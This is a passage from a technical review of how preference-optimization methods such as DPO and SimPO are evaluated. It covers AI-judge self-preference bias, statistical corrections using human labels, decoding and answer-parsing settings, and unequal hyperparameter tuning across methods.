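AI judges also tend to favor their own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, looked for this bias on public leaderboards. A preview version of GPT-4 ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2, where it was the judge, than on Chatbot Arena. A one-place difference for one model is very little evidence. In AlpacaEval's default set-up, though, GPT-4 Turbo compares every answer with one of its own, so a bias toward its own style would lower all win rates, but least for methods whose answers resemble its own.

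Models often acquire such a resemblance from their training data. Li and colleagues use the term *preference leakage* for a judge's bias toward models trained on data from the judge or a related model. In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

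Let *W*ᵢⱼ be the win rate of model *i*'s student when model *j* is the judge, and let *W̄*ᵢ be the average of *W*ᵢᵢ and *W*ᵢⱼ, with *W̄*ⱼ defined in the same way for the other student. The leakage score for the two teachers is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 62% and the rival's student 38%, the score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%.

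Tsai and colleagues cite about 24% as the average score when the judge also generated the training data. The original figure, 23.6%, is an average over the two benchmarks for only one pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral as the student. Across all six combinations of teachers and students, the scores range from −0.1% to 27.9%, with a mean of about 15%. Both scores for GPT-4o and Llama are close to zero, so subtracting a constant would not correct for leakage.

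The score also depends on how the judge is related to the training data. The following figures are for Mistral models trained on outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation or training method | Leakage score, average of two benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Same model, supervised fine-tuning | 23.6% |
| Judge from the same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Judge from an older series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o) | 2.8% |
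| Same model, DPO | 5.2% |
| Same model, examples in the prompt without training | −2.7% |

The DPO row is the most relevant to preference optimization. The teacher only chose the better of two answers in that case, and the scores were 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.7% on Arena-Hard. The table gives no error margins, and the −2.7% in the last row suggests that scores of this size could be noise. The evidence for strong leakage therefore comes from models that imitate the judge's text.

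The main runs of Tsai and colleagues fall between these cases. GPT-4o wrote one candidate answer per prompt, rated all the candidates, and later judged the trained models. When Llama 70B replaced it as the rater, 38% of the length-controlled gain disappeared. Some of that lost gain may have come from GPT-4o favoring models trained on its own ratings, in which case Llama is a better rater than the figure suggests.

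Comparisons between methods trained on the same data are safer, because leakage should raise all their win rates, though not necessarily by the same amount. Most of the work discussed so far uses UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, as training data and a GPT-4 model as judge. A method that fits the training preferences more closely may also match GPT-4's taste more closely, which would raise its win rate more.

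The bias seems to work through surface features. The judges could not reliably pick out their own students' answers, but a small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, this reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. (The 17.5% baseline differs from the earlier figure partly because the researchers had to use a newer version of Gemini as judge.) In a separate test on pairs with human labels, changing the judge's instructions didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set cut a measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

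People can also exploit a judge's weaknesses deliberately. Tsai and colleagues note that a model scored highly on AlpacaEval 2 by giving the same crafted answer to every prompt.

### Correlation with human rankings

The rankings from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard closely match those from Chatbot Arena, and researchers often cite this to defend the two benchmarks. But the match comes mainly from differences between models that are much larger than the differences between training methods.

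Suppose the true win rates of 20 models have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the judge's bias toward or against each model has a standard deviation of 3 points. Measured and true win rates will then have a correlation of about 0.98. But if two models' true win rates differ by 2 points and the judge's biases toward them are independent, the judge will put them in the wrong order 32% of the time, even with an unlimited number of prompts.

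The judge's bias probably affects two variants of DPO in much the same way if they share a starting model and data, which would make mistakes in comparing them rarer. Its effects differ more if one variant writes longer answers or sounds more like GPT-4. The correlation over 20 models can't show which case applies.

Xu and colleagues compared 20 models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, and length-controlled AlpacaEval still put 17 of the 190 pairs in the wrong order. Their human ranking was a version of Chatbot Arena adjusted for the style of the answers, so part of the improvement from length control may come from applying similar corrections to both rankings.

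A correlation also applies to the particular combination of prompts, judge and opponent used to measure it. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the published correlation was measured with AlpacaEval's default judge and opponent, and they replaced both. Their results may match human preferences just as closely, or more closely, but the published correlation is not evidence that they do.

### Estimating the human win rate from both sources

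Researchers can use a small human study to measure an AI judge's errors, not only how often it agrees with human raters. They can then use those error measurements to correct the win rate from a much larger set of AI judgments.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the judge picks the tested model when people prefer it, and *q*₀ the probability that it picks the opponent when people prefer the opponent. If the human win rate is *W*, the judge will report *p* on average, and solving for *W* gives the correction:

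$$p=Wq_1+(1-W)(1-q_0)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat W=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Suppose people compare 200 pairs of answers and prefer the tested model's answer in 100 of them. The judge agrees with them on 90 of those 100 pairs, and on 70 of the 100 where they prefer the opponent's, so *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7. In total, the judge picks the tested model on 120 of the 200 pairs, or 60%. On another 805 prompts without human judgments, it picks the tested model 57% of the time. The corrected win rate is (0.57 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 45%.

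This estimate has a standard error of 5.6 points. The 200 human judgments alone give 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the correction here is less precise than ignoring the AI judge. Dividing by 0.6 magnifies every error in the numerator, and the formula does not directly use the win rate from the human judgments.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human win rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

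$$\hat W=\bar W_{\text{people}}+\lambda\,(p_{\text{large}}-p_{\text{small}})$$

Here *p*_large is the judge's win rate on the prompts without human judgments, and *p*_small is its win rate on the pairs that people also judged. In the example they are 57% and 60%, which suggests that the 200 pairs happened to favor the tested model slightly. The original method sets λ to 1 and gives 47%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, which is no more precise than using the human judgments alone. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the standard error. Here λ is about 0.5 and the estimate is 48.5%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. About 286 human judgments alone would give the same precision, so the 805 extra AI judgments improved precision about as much as 86 more human ones would have.

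The judge's accuracy mostly determines how much human work it can save. The next table shows how many human judgments each method needs to match the precision of 100 human judgments used alone. It assumes a true win rate of 50%, equal error rates in both directions, and unlimited AI judgments.

| Judge's agreement with people | Correction by error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 525 | 84 |
| 80% | 178 | 64 |
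| 90% | 56 | 36 |
| 95% | 23 | 19 |

The correction by error rates saves work only if agreement exceeds about 85%. PPI++ never does worse than people alone under these assumptions, because it can set λ close to zero, but a mediocre judge doesn't help it much. With the verdicts of GPT-4 on the DPO pairs, it would save at most 11% of the human judgments using the concise prompt and 17% using the simple one. (The simple prompt does better because only the correlation with human verdicts matters here. The human judgments take care of the bias.)

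Newer judges have not necessarily made this much easier. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. The paper trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, in order to filter out AI judgments that are likely to be wrong. But some of the disagreement is noise that no judge can predict, because one person's verdict is an imprecise measure of what people in general prefer.

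Lee and colleagues tested their correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes to measure its errors. The correction reduced the bias for all six models they studied, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time. But those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to separate two variants of DPO. None of the seven judges they examined on this benchmark was accurate enough for the correction to beat human judgments alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval data, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

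They prefer correcting for the judge's error rates to prediction-powered inference because the correction still works when the human-labeled pairs have a different win rate from the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Researchers comparing nine methods in a table might therefore be tempted to measure the judge's error rates once and apply the correction to every row.

Fiedler shows that correcting for an AI judge's errors can make a comparison less accurate. On the biology questions, Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Applying the same correction to both models turned Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 33.0, compared with 12.7 without correction. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead,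 but by 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. On the math questions, its estimates were within about 1 point of the truth.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, and the difference between models, before relying on a correction. A similar *J* for both models doesn't prove that they can safely share a correction. On the math questions, the shared correction produced a false lead even though the differences in *J* could have been chance. Each method therefore needs its own human labels, which removes much of the saving. Researchers can still collect those labels where they are most useful. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to studies that use earlier votes to choose which models people compare next.

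The simplest way to compare two training methods is to have people compare their answers directly, as in the DPO study. If the true win rate is 53%, a study needs about 2,200 independent human judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With PPI++ and unlimited AI judgments, the number of human judgments needed falls to about 1,800 if the AI judge agrees with people 70% of the time, 1,400 at 80%, and 800 at 90%. The DPO study's 272 human judgments of DPO against PPO were enough for the same 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of about 60%.

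## Settings used to generate and score the answers

The same model can write very different answers to a prompt, and the answer a judge sees depends on settings that researchers choose after training. Papers usually describe these settings in a line or two of an appendix, but changing them can move a score by as much as changing the training method.

### What each setting does

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability *p*ᵢ, and the temperature *T* rescales these probabilities before the software draws a token:

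$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of *T* = 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher ones shift it toward less likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1.

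Suppose a model can continue a sentence with A or B, which are both fine, or with C, which is a mistake. Preference optimization has made the model more confident in A.

| Setting | Starting model: A / B / C | Trained model: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 52% / 33% / 16% | 78% / 16% / 6% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 90% / 8% / 2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% / 20% / 2% | 99% / 1% / 0% |
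| Temperature 1, top-p 0.85 | 67% / 33% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |

With top-p at 0.85, the starting model still varies its answers, while the trained model always writes A.

Small chances of a mistake add up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of spoiling the answer, 26% of 300-token answers go wrong, and at 0.5% per token, 78% do.

A repetition penalty makes a model less likely to generate tokens that have already appeared in the prompt or the answer. This can stop the model from getting stuck in a loop, but some tasks require repetition. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested several penalties on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A value of 1.2, which discourages repetition, slightly improved the result on AlpacaEval 2. On the math test GSM8K, the model did best at 0.9, which encourages repetition, probably because a solution has to restate numbers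 from the question.

A limit on answer length can cut answers off. In an example printed by Kim and colleagues, a DPO model's reply to a question about music stops mid-sentence, apparently because it reached the limit. GPT-4 preferred the other answer and criticized the reply as unfocused, without mentioning that its ending was missing. Length limits most hurt training methods that produce long answers.

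The problem is worse for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that a length limit copied from an older set-up can cut such a model off before it reaches its answer, and the response is then marked wrong.

### Why methods respond differently to the same temperature

Preference optimization usually concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, to a degree that varies by method. Kim and colleagues measured this effect on dialogue with Pythia-2.8B. They compared their own method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO, unrelated to the prompt rewriter of the same name), with f-DPO and f-PO. The f-DPO method replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance, while f-PO uses such measures to match the model to a target distribution. Higher entropy means more varied answers, and the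 win rates are against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Training | Entropy | Win rate at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.51 | 33.5% |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 3.35 | 34.5% |
| BPO, best version | 3.01 | 57.0% |
| DPO | 2.80 | 48.5% |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 2.53 | 54.5% |
| f-DPO, χ² | 2.37 | 53.5% |

A model with high entropy draws more unlikely tokens at temperature 1.0, so lowering the temperature may help it more. The forward-KL model trails DPO by 14 points at 1.0, and some of that gap might disappear at 0.5. But entropy doesn't determine the win rate, since the best version of BPO has both more variety and a higher win rate than DPO.

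The mathematics of DPO suggests a further reason to expect such effects. If temperature acted on whole answers, sampling from the best model under the RLHF objective (the starting model reweighted by exp(*r*/β)) would give

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1/T}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta T}\right)$$

If temperature applied to whole answers, a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect on the reward term as halving β, and it would also sharpen the starting model. In practice, temperature acts on one token at a time, so the match is only approximate. Still, if a method wins at temperature 1 because it produces a more concentrated model, a competing method may be able to get part of that advantage from a lower temperature, without retraining.

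### Temperature curves for DPO and its competitors

*Direct Preference Optimization* is unusual in reporting win rates over a range of temperatures. Its summarization experiment varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and used GPT-4 to compare each summary with a human-written one. At temperature 0, which was best for PPO, DPO's win rate was 61% and PPO's was 57%. The paper treats 0.25 as the best temperature for DPO. DPO's lead grew as the temperature rose, because PPO was much more sensitive to temperature and could fall to the level of the untrained GPT-J model.

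In the human study described earlier, people preferred PPO at temperature 0 to the same model at temperature 1 in 83% of their judgments, and they preferred DPO to PPO in 58%. In log-odds, changing the temperature had about five times as much effect as changing the method.

DPO's win rate did not always hold up better than PPO's as the temperature rose. In the paper's test of the two models on news articles, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.25 lowered DPO's win rate from 36% to 31% and PPO's from 26% to 23%, so DPO stayed ahead but lost slightly more. These temperatures cover only the low end of the range, though, and PPO's collapse on Reddit posts happened at high temperatures.

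Kim and colleagues repeated the summarization comparison with newer methods and also found that lower temperatures worked better. BPO had the highest win rate at every temperature they tried. At a temperature of 0.25, it won 61.0% of comparisons, against 52.5% for f-PO, 47.0% for DPO and 46.0% for f-DPO. The test used only 100 prompts, with two judgments each, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points. BPO's lead over DPO is at least two standard errors, but its lead over f-PO could be noise.

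For dialogue, they found the opposite pattern and chose a temperature of 1.0 because it generally gave the highest win rate. They chart these results with standard deviations, which few preference-optimization papers do when comparing temperatures. With 100 prompts, however, a difference of a few points between neighboring temperatures means little. The two tasks together suggest that a good temperature for summaries may be a bad one for conversation.

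### Greedy decoding against sampling

Song and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2024, with models that are now old. They ran seven of them with greedy decoding and also sampled 16 sets of answers at temperature 1, without nucleus sampling. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled win rates, with standard deviations across the 16 sets.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, greedy | AlpacaEval 2, sampled (SD) | Arena-Hard, greedy | Arena-Hard, sampled (SD) |
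|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.6% | 50.1% (0.8) | 80.1% | 75.2% (1.3) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.8% | 29.2% (0.9) | 23.5% | 18.4% (0.7) |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 19.1% (2.5) | 23.7% | 16.1% (0.9) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.4% | 13.0% (1.0) | 12.5% | 12.6% (0.6) |

Sampling scored higher than greedy decoding for six of the seven models on AlpacaEval 2, though often by a tiny margin. Greedy decoding scored higher for six of the seven on Arena-Hard. Song and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because of their prompts. About half of AlpacaEval's prompts ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve programming, where a single wrong token can ruin an answer. Mistral was the exception on both benchmarks, so a fixed correction for the decoding method wouldn't work for every model.

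The reported ranking can also change with the decoding method. On Arena-Hard, Qwen leads Llama by only 0.2 points with greedy decoding, which is effectively a tie, but Llama leads by 2.3 points with sampling.

The standard deviations measure how much a score changes when the same model answers the same prompts again, a measurement missing from the error estimates discussed earlier. They also include any randomness in the judge. For Llama on AlpacaEval 2, the standard deviation is 0.9 points. If the total sampling error of a single evaluation is about 1.4 to 1.6 points, random variation in the answers accounts for roughly a third of the variance. Qwen's scores varied far more, and its best and worst runs were 8.6 points apart.

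Song and colleagues then tested models that the SimPO team had trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with preference-optimization methods such as DPO, KTO and SimPO. After this training, scores varied less between sampled runs on several tasks, including AlpacaEval 2, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. This fits the idea that training narrows the range of answers. The evidence for this is fairly good on AlpacaEval 2, because a win rate would normally vary more as it rises toward 50%.

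In a separate test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, higher temperatures slightly improved the AlpacaEval 2 result. At a temperature of 1.5, the model still did relatively well on open-ended prompts but did poorly on math and code. Testing a high temperature only on AlpacaEval 2 would not reveal the problems with math and code.

The choice of decoding mode can reverse the apparent effect of training. In later work, Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is not preference optimization, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. With greedy decoding and no long reasoning, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 26.7%. With the model's reasoning mode on, it fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. The greedy gain is only five of the exam's 30 problems. Even if the trained model still solved every problem the original had solved, a sign test would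 give *p* = 0.06. The drop in reasoning mode is better supported, because Verma averaged several seeds and found that the drop exceeded the confidence interval.

### Where the usual temperatures come from

The temperatures that Yuan and colleagues used on AlpacaEval 2 in 2026 were originally chosen for models from 2023 and 2024. *SimPO* took 0.7 for the base Mistral model from the AlpacaEval configuration for Zephyr, and 0.5 for the instruct Mistral model from a model by the company Snorkel. Zephyr and the Snorkel model were both trained with DPO. For the base Llama model, the SimPO team tried five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 with DPO and used the best one, 0.9, for every method. They also used 0.9 for the instruct Llama model.

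Yuan and colleagues adopted all these values and also used the temperature of 0.5 for a newer, 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Kim and colleagues also followed SimPO's decoding settings on this benchmark. None of these temperatures came from a search with SimPO, BPO or HyPO.

Copying the settings is useful because it removes one difference between papers. In this case it probably favors DPO, if it favors any method. The SimPO search may also have raised DPO's score through luck, by about 1 point if the five temperatures are equally good and each score has an independent error of 0.9 points. SimPO's and HyPO's leads over DPO are therefore unlikely to come from a temperature chosen to suit them. The temperature may still put KTO and CPO at a disadvantage, since they might do better at a different one.

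Comparisons between different starting models are less reliable. Yuan and colleagues' DPO results differ by 18 points between the base Mistral model and the instruct Llama model, but they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so some of the difference may come from temperature.

The SimPO paper and Yuan and colleagues both sampled answers on AlpacaEval 2 but used greedy decoding on Arena-Hard. On the instruct Llama model, SimPO's lead over DPO is 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. Either the prompts or the decoding could explain the difference. Running one benchmark with both decoding methods would help separate the two explanations.

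Matching the temperature isn't enough to make results agree. Before any preference optimization, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% in the SimPO paper at temperature 0.9, but an average of 29.2% in Song and colleagues' tests at 1.0. The 3.2-point gap is more than three times the variation between sampled runs. Such a small difference in temperature seems unlikely to explain it, so some other difference in the set-up probably contributed.

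### One temperature for all, or the best for each

Suppose two methods have these win rates:

| Method | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 42% | 44% | 44% |
| B | 43% | 42% | 38% | 43% |

Depending on the temperature chosen, a paper could report that method B wins by 3 points, that the methods are tied, or that method A wins by 6 points, even if it used the same temperature for both methods in each comparison.

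Comparing models at the same temperature shows which is better for someone who will use that temperature. This is the right comparison if, for example, a company runs all its models at 0.7. It is less informative about the training methods in general, because a method can lose just because its model works best at a different temperature.

Using the best temperature for each method measures what a developer could get from each model with some effort, which seems closer to the intended claim of most papers on training methods. But the researchers must choose the temperatures on separate prompts, or the winning scores will be too high, and they must try the same number of values for every method. For nine methods, five temperatures and 200 extra prompts, the search takes 9,000 judgments per starting model, on top of the 7,245 for the main AlpacaEval 2 results. This would more than double the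 number of judgments but require no extra training.

Neither comparison accounts for how varied the answers are. If users want several different drafts, a better test would compare the methods' win rates at temperatures where their answers are equally varied. Similarly, in an experiment on movie reviews, *Direct Preference Optimization* compared the rewards that methods reached at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

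The DPO paper compared summaries in both ways. Its figures of 61% and 57% come from sampling both methods at temperature 0, which was the best setting for PPO. Its human study used the temperature that the paper described as best for each method, 0.25 for DPO and 0 for PPO.

### How strictly the scorer reads an answer

Papers on preference optimization often add a mathematics test to check that training hasn't damaged other abilities. These tests need no judge because each problem has a correct answer, but software still has to find the model's answer in its text. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports two ways of doing this on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. In the standard evaluation software, the strict method accepts only a number that follows a prescribed marker, while the flexible method takes the last number in the text.

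| Model (Qwen 2.5) | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The untrained 3B model scores 10.7% with strict reading and 62.9% with flexible reading of the same answers. Whether training seems to help also depends on this choice, since DPO raises the 3B model's score by 5.8 points with strict reading but lowers it by 20.0 points with flexible reading.

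The gap between the strict and flexible scores shrank after training, mostly because the flexible scores fell. Li describes the smaller gap as a partial improvement in formatting, and SFT and DPO did raise the strict scores. SimPO lowered both scores. The flexible results suggest that all three methods made the 3B model worse at producing the right number, or at least at ending with it.

At 7B, SimPO ranks first with strict reading and fourth of five with flexible reading. Li's finding that SimPO goes from worst at small sizes to best at 7B therefore depends on the strict score. Li attributes SimPO's higher strict score to unusually reliable formatting, but that alone can't explain why the strict score is higher than the flexible one. Most likely, the model sometimes gives the right answer in the right place and then keeps writing, so flexible reading picks up a later number. Stopping generation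 after the answer could change the ranking again.

Strict reading makes sense if another program has to use the output, but flexible reading is usually closer to a test of mathematical ability. The choice matters when judging side effects. *SimPO* found that almost every method except ORPO lowered GSM8K scores for at least one starting model, and suggested the training data, the training settings or a mismatched chat template as possible causes. A template mismatch could lower the score without reducing mathematical ability, and comparing strict and flexible scores would be a quick first check for this.

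## Whether the competing methods were tuned equally well

On Li's mathematics test, SimPO ranks first or fourth among five trained 7B models, depending on how the software reads the answers. It might also have ranked differently with another value of the setting β, because Li used one at least twenty times smaller than those SimPO's developers used. Every training method has such settings, so a new method can win a comparison because its developers tuned its settings but not those of the competing methods.

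### What a search for settings is worth

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) measured how much two methods, ORPO and ASFT, gain from changes outside their central ideas. ASFT raises the probability of each better answer and lowers that of each worse one without comparing the two. Both methods originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage, and neither had a β.

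The first change was to split the training into two stages. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%. DPO scored 23.4%, so a paper that ran ORPO in its original form would have put it almost 9 points behind DPO, even though the two methods are practically tied when ORPO is trained in two stages.

The second change was to add β and search for its best value. In a set-up with more fine-tuning data, using the best β instead of 1 raised the LC win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT. ORPO came first of eight methods with its best β, but would have come fourth, behind DPO, with β = 1. On a summarization task, the search raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points.

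The learning rate can matter as much as β. In experiments by Tsai and colleagues, changing it moved results by 5 to 10 points, which is more than the improvement many new methods claim.

Part of the gain from searching over settings is luck. If 24 settings were equally good and each result had an independent error of 1.3 points, the best result would be about 2.5 points too high. A competing method that is run only once does not get this advantage.

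### Copied, reused and shared settings

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024), first released as a "Hitchhiker's Guide", describes a common practice in which researchers search for the best version of their own method and compare it with a competing method at fixed default settings. Researchers may do this without intending an unfair advantage, because searches take a lot of compute, they know their own method best, and using a competitor's published settings seems like the faithful choice.

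Yuan and colleagues did better in one respect, since they ran a small search for every method they trained themselves. But the models they took from the SimPO team had been tuned with a different search. Yuan and colleagues also selected models by the lowest loss on held-out pairs, but the DPO loss contains β, so losses from models trained with different values of β aren't directly comparable. In the example from the first section, the same shift in probabilities gives a loss of 0.22 with β = 1 and 0.63 with β = 0.1, although the answers would be equally good.

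A new method may also come with extra adjustments. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) combined parts of several DPO variants into one method and also adjusted the optimization settings. Both changes contributed to the rise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC win rate from 22.9% to 51.7%. They did search DPO's and IPO's settings separately, and found that DPO did better. They also tried adding a margin to DPO at its best β, and the results got steadily worse as the margin grew. Yuan and colleagues did not test HyPO's margin of 10 on DPO, but this result is some reason to think it would not have helped.

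Other papers give every method the same settings. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) fixes τ at 1.0 for all methods, explicitly for fairness. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) reruns the competing methods with the same configuration as its own. Sharing settings makes sense when the new method is DPO with one extra term, as it is in the 2024 paper, because the settings have the same function in both formulas.

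When the formulas differ more, the same number can have very different effects. DPO multiplies β by the log-probability of a whole answer, while SimPO multiplies it by the average per token. For a 100-token answer, SimPO therefore needs a β of 10 to weight the log-probability as heavily as DPO does with 0.1. The best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found also changed a great deal between models and tasks:

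| Starting model and task | Best β, DPO | Best β, SimPO | Best β, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 20 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 20 | 0.005 |

The choice between some neighboring values was probably due to chance, but chance can hardly explain a 40-fold range for SimPO or a 700-fold range for ORPO. The β chosen for ORPO in a chat experiment would be far from the best value for mathematics.

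### Eight methods with a search for each

In their main experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each of eight methods separately. They first fine-tuned Llama models with three and eight billion parameters on about 208,000 example conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback with at least six values of β per method and up to four learning rates. The table below shows the number of settings for the 8B model, based on the grids in their appendix.

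Four of the methods are *pairwise*, meaning their loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers. The other four are *pointwise*, and their loss has separate terms for the better and worse answers.

| Method | Type | Settings tried at 8B | LC, 3B | LC, 8B | Raw, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 18 | 11.4% | 26.8% | 23.7% | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | 18 | 11.2% | 28.2% | 24.4% | 19.1% |
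| SimPO | pairwise | 7 | 10.6% | 27.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 24 | 10.7% | 28.3% | 28.6% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28 | 10.4% | 23.2% | 19.0% | 17.3% |
| NCA | pointwise | 36 | 10.3% | 23.2% | 18.7% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 24 | 10.6% | 23.2% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 24 | 10.6% | 20.8% | 16.3% | 13.5% |

At 3B, all eight LC win rates lie between 10.3% and 11.4%. At 8B, the pairwise methods reach 26.8% to 28.3% and the pointwise methods 20.8% to 23.2%. The LC differences within the pairwise group are small enough to be noise. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* warns that different seeds alone can change win rates by 3 to 4 points.

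Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, every method performs about as well as DPO or worse. The length-controlled win rates fit that conclusion, but ORPO leads DPO by 4.9 points in raw win rate, which is 2.7 standard errors even if the judgments are uncorrelated. Correcting for length cuts the lead to 1.4 points. So whether the pairwise methods can be distinguished depends partly on whether one accepts the length correction.

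The evidence that the two groups differ is stronger. If the pairwise label had nothing to do with the results, the four pairwise methods would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places. This calculation assumes that the researchers chose the grouping before they saw the results. But the first version of the paper, from February 2025, had already reported the pattern for Llama before the ICML 2026 version added new models. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one on all three measures. The same was true of Qwen 14B's average mathematics scores, but the groups overlapped for Qwen 7B.

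The Qwen experiments also include a better-controlled test, in which Gorbatovski and colleagues put AlphaPO's score for each answer into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. At 14B, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on six mathematics benchmarks and the pointwise version averaged 29.2%. At 7B, the gap was only 0.2 points.

Their explanation is that adding the same amount to both answers' scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. A pointwise method therefore also pushes the model to adjust the average score for each prompt, which may use up capacity it needs for telling answers apart. In simulations with very small neural networks, pointwise and pairwise methods differed only when average scores varied between prompts and the network was neither too small nor too large. This fits the language-model results, but it doesn't show that the same mechanism produced them.

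In the first version of their paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues proved that as β approaches zero, the training steps of IPO, SimPO and three of the pointwise methods point in the same direction as DPO's. That would suggest similar results at small β, but the later experiments show that the proof does not settle how the methods compare at the β values that work best.

### Choosing settings on the test prompts

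Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the settings by their LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then reported results on the same benchmark. The winning scores are therefore probably too high, and methods with more settings could benefit more. If all settings of a method were equally good and the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, picking the best of NCA's 36 settings would inflate its score by about 1 point more than picking the best of SimPO's 7.

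That bias cannot explain the gap between the groups, because the pointwise methods had more settings to choose from and still scored lower. The gap is also almost as large on Arena-Hard, which was not used in the selection. The pairwise methods average 4.9 points more there, compared with 5.1 points more on AlpacaEval 2.

Choosing each method's single best setting has more effect on the ranking within the pairwise group. The next comparison instead uses the mean of each method's three best settings at 8B.

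| Method | Best setting | Mean of the three best |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8% | 26.2% |
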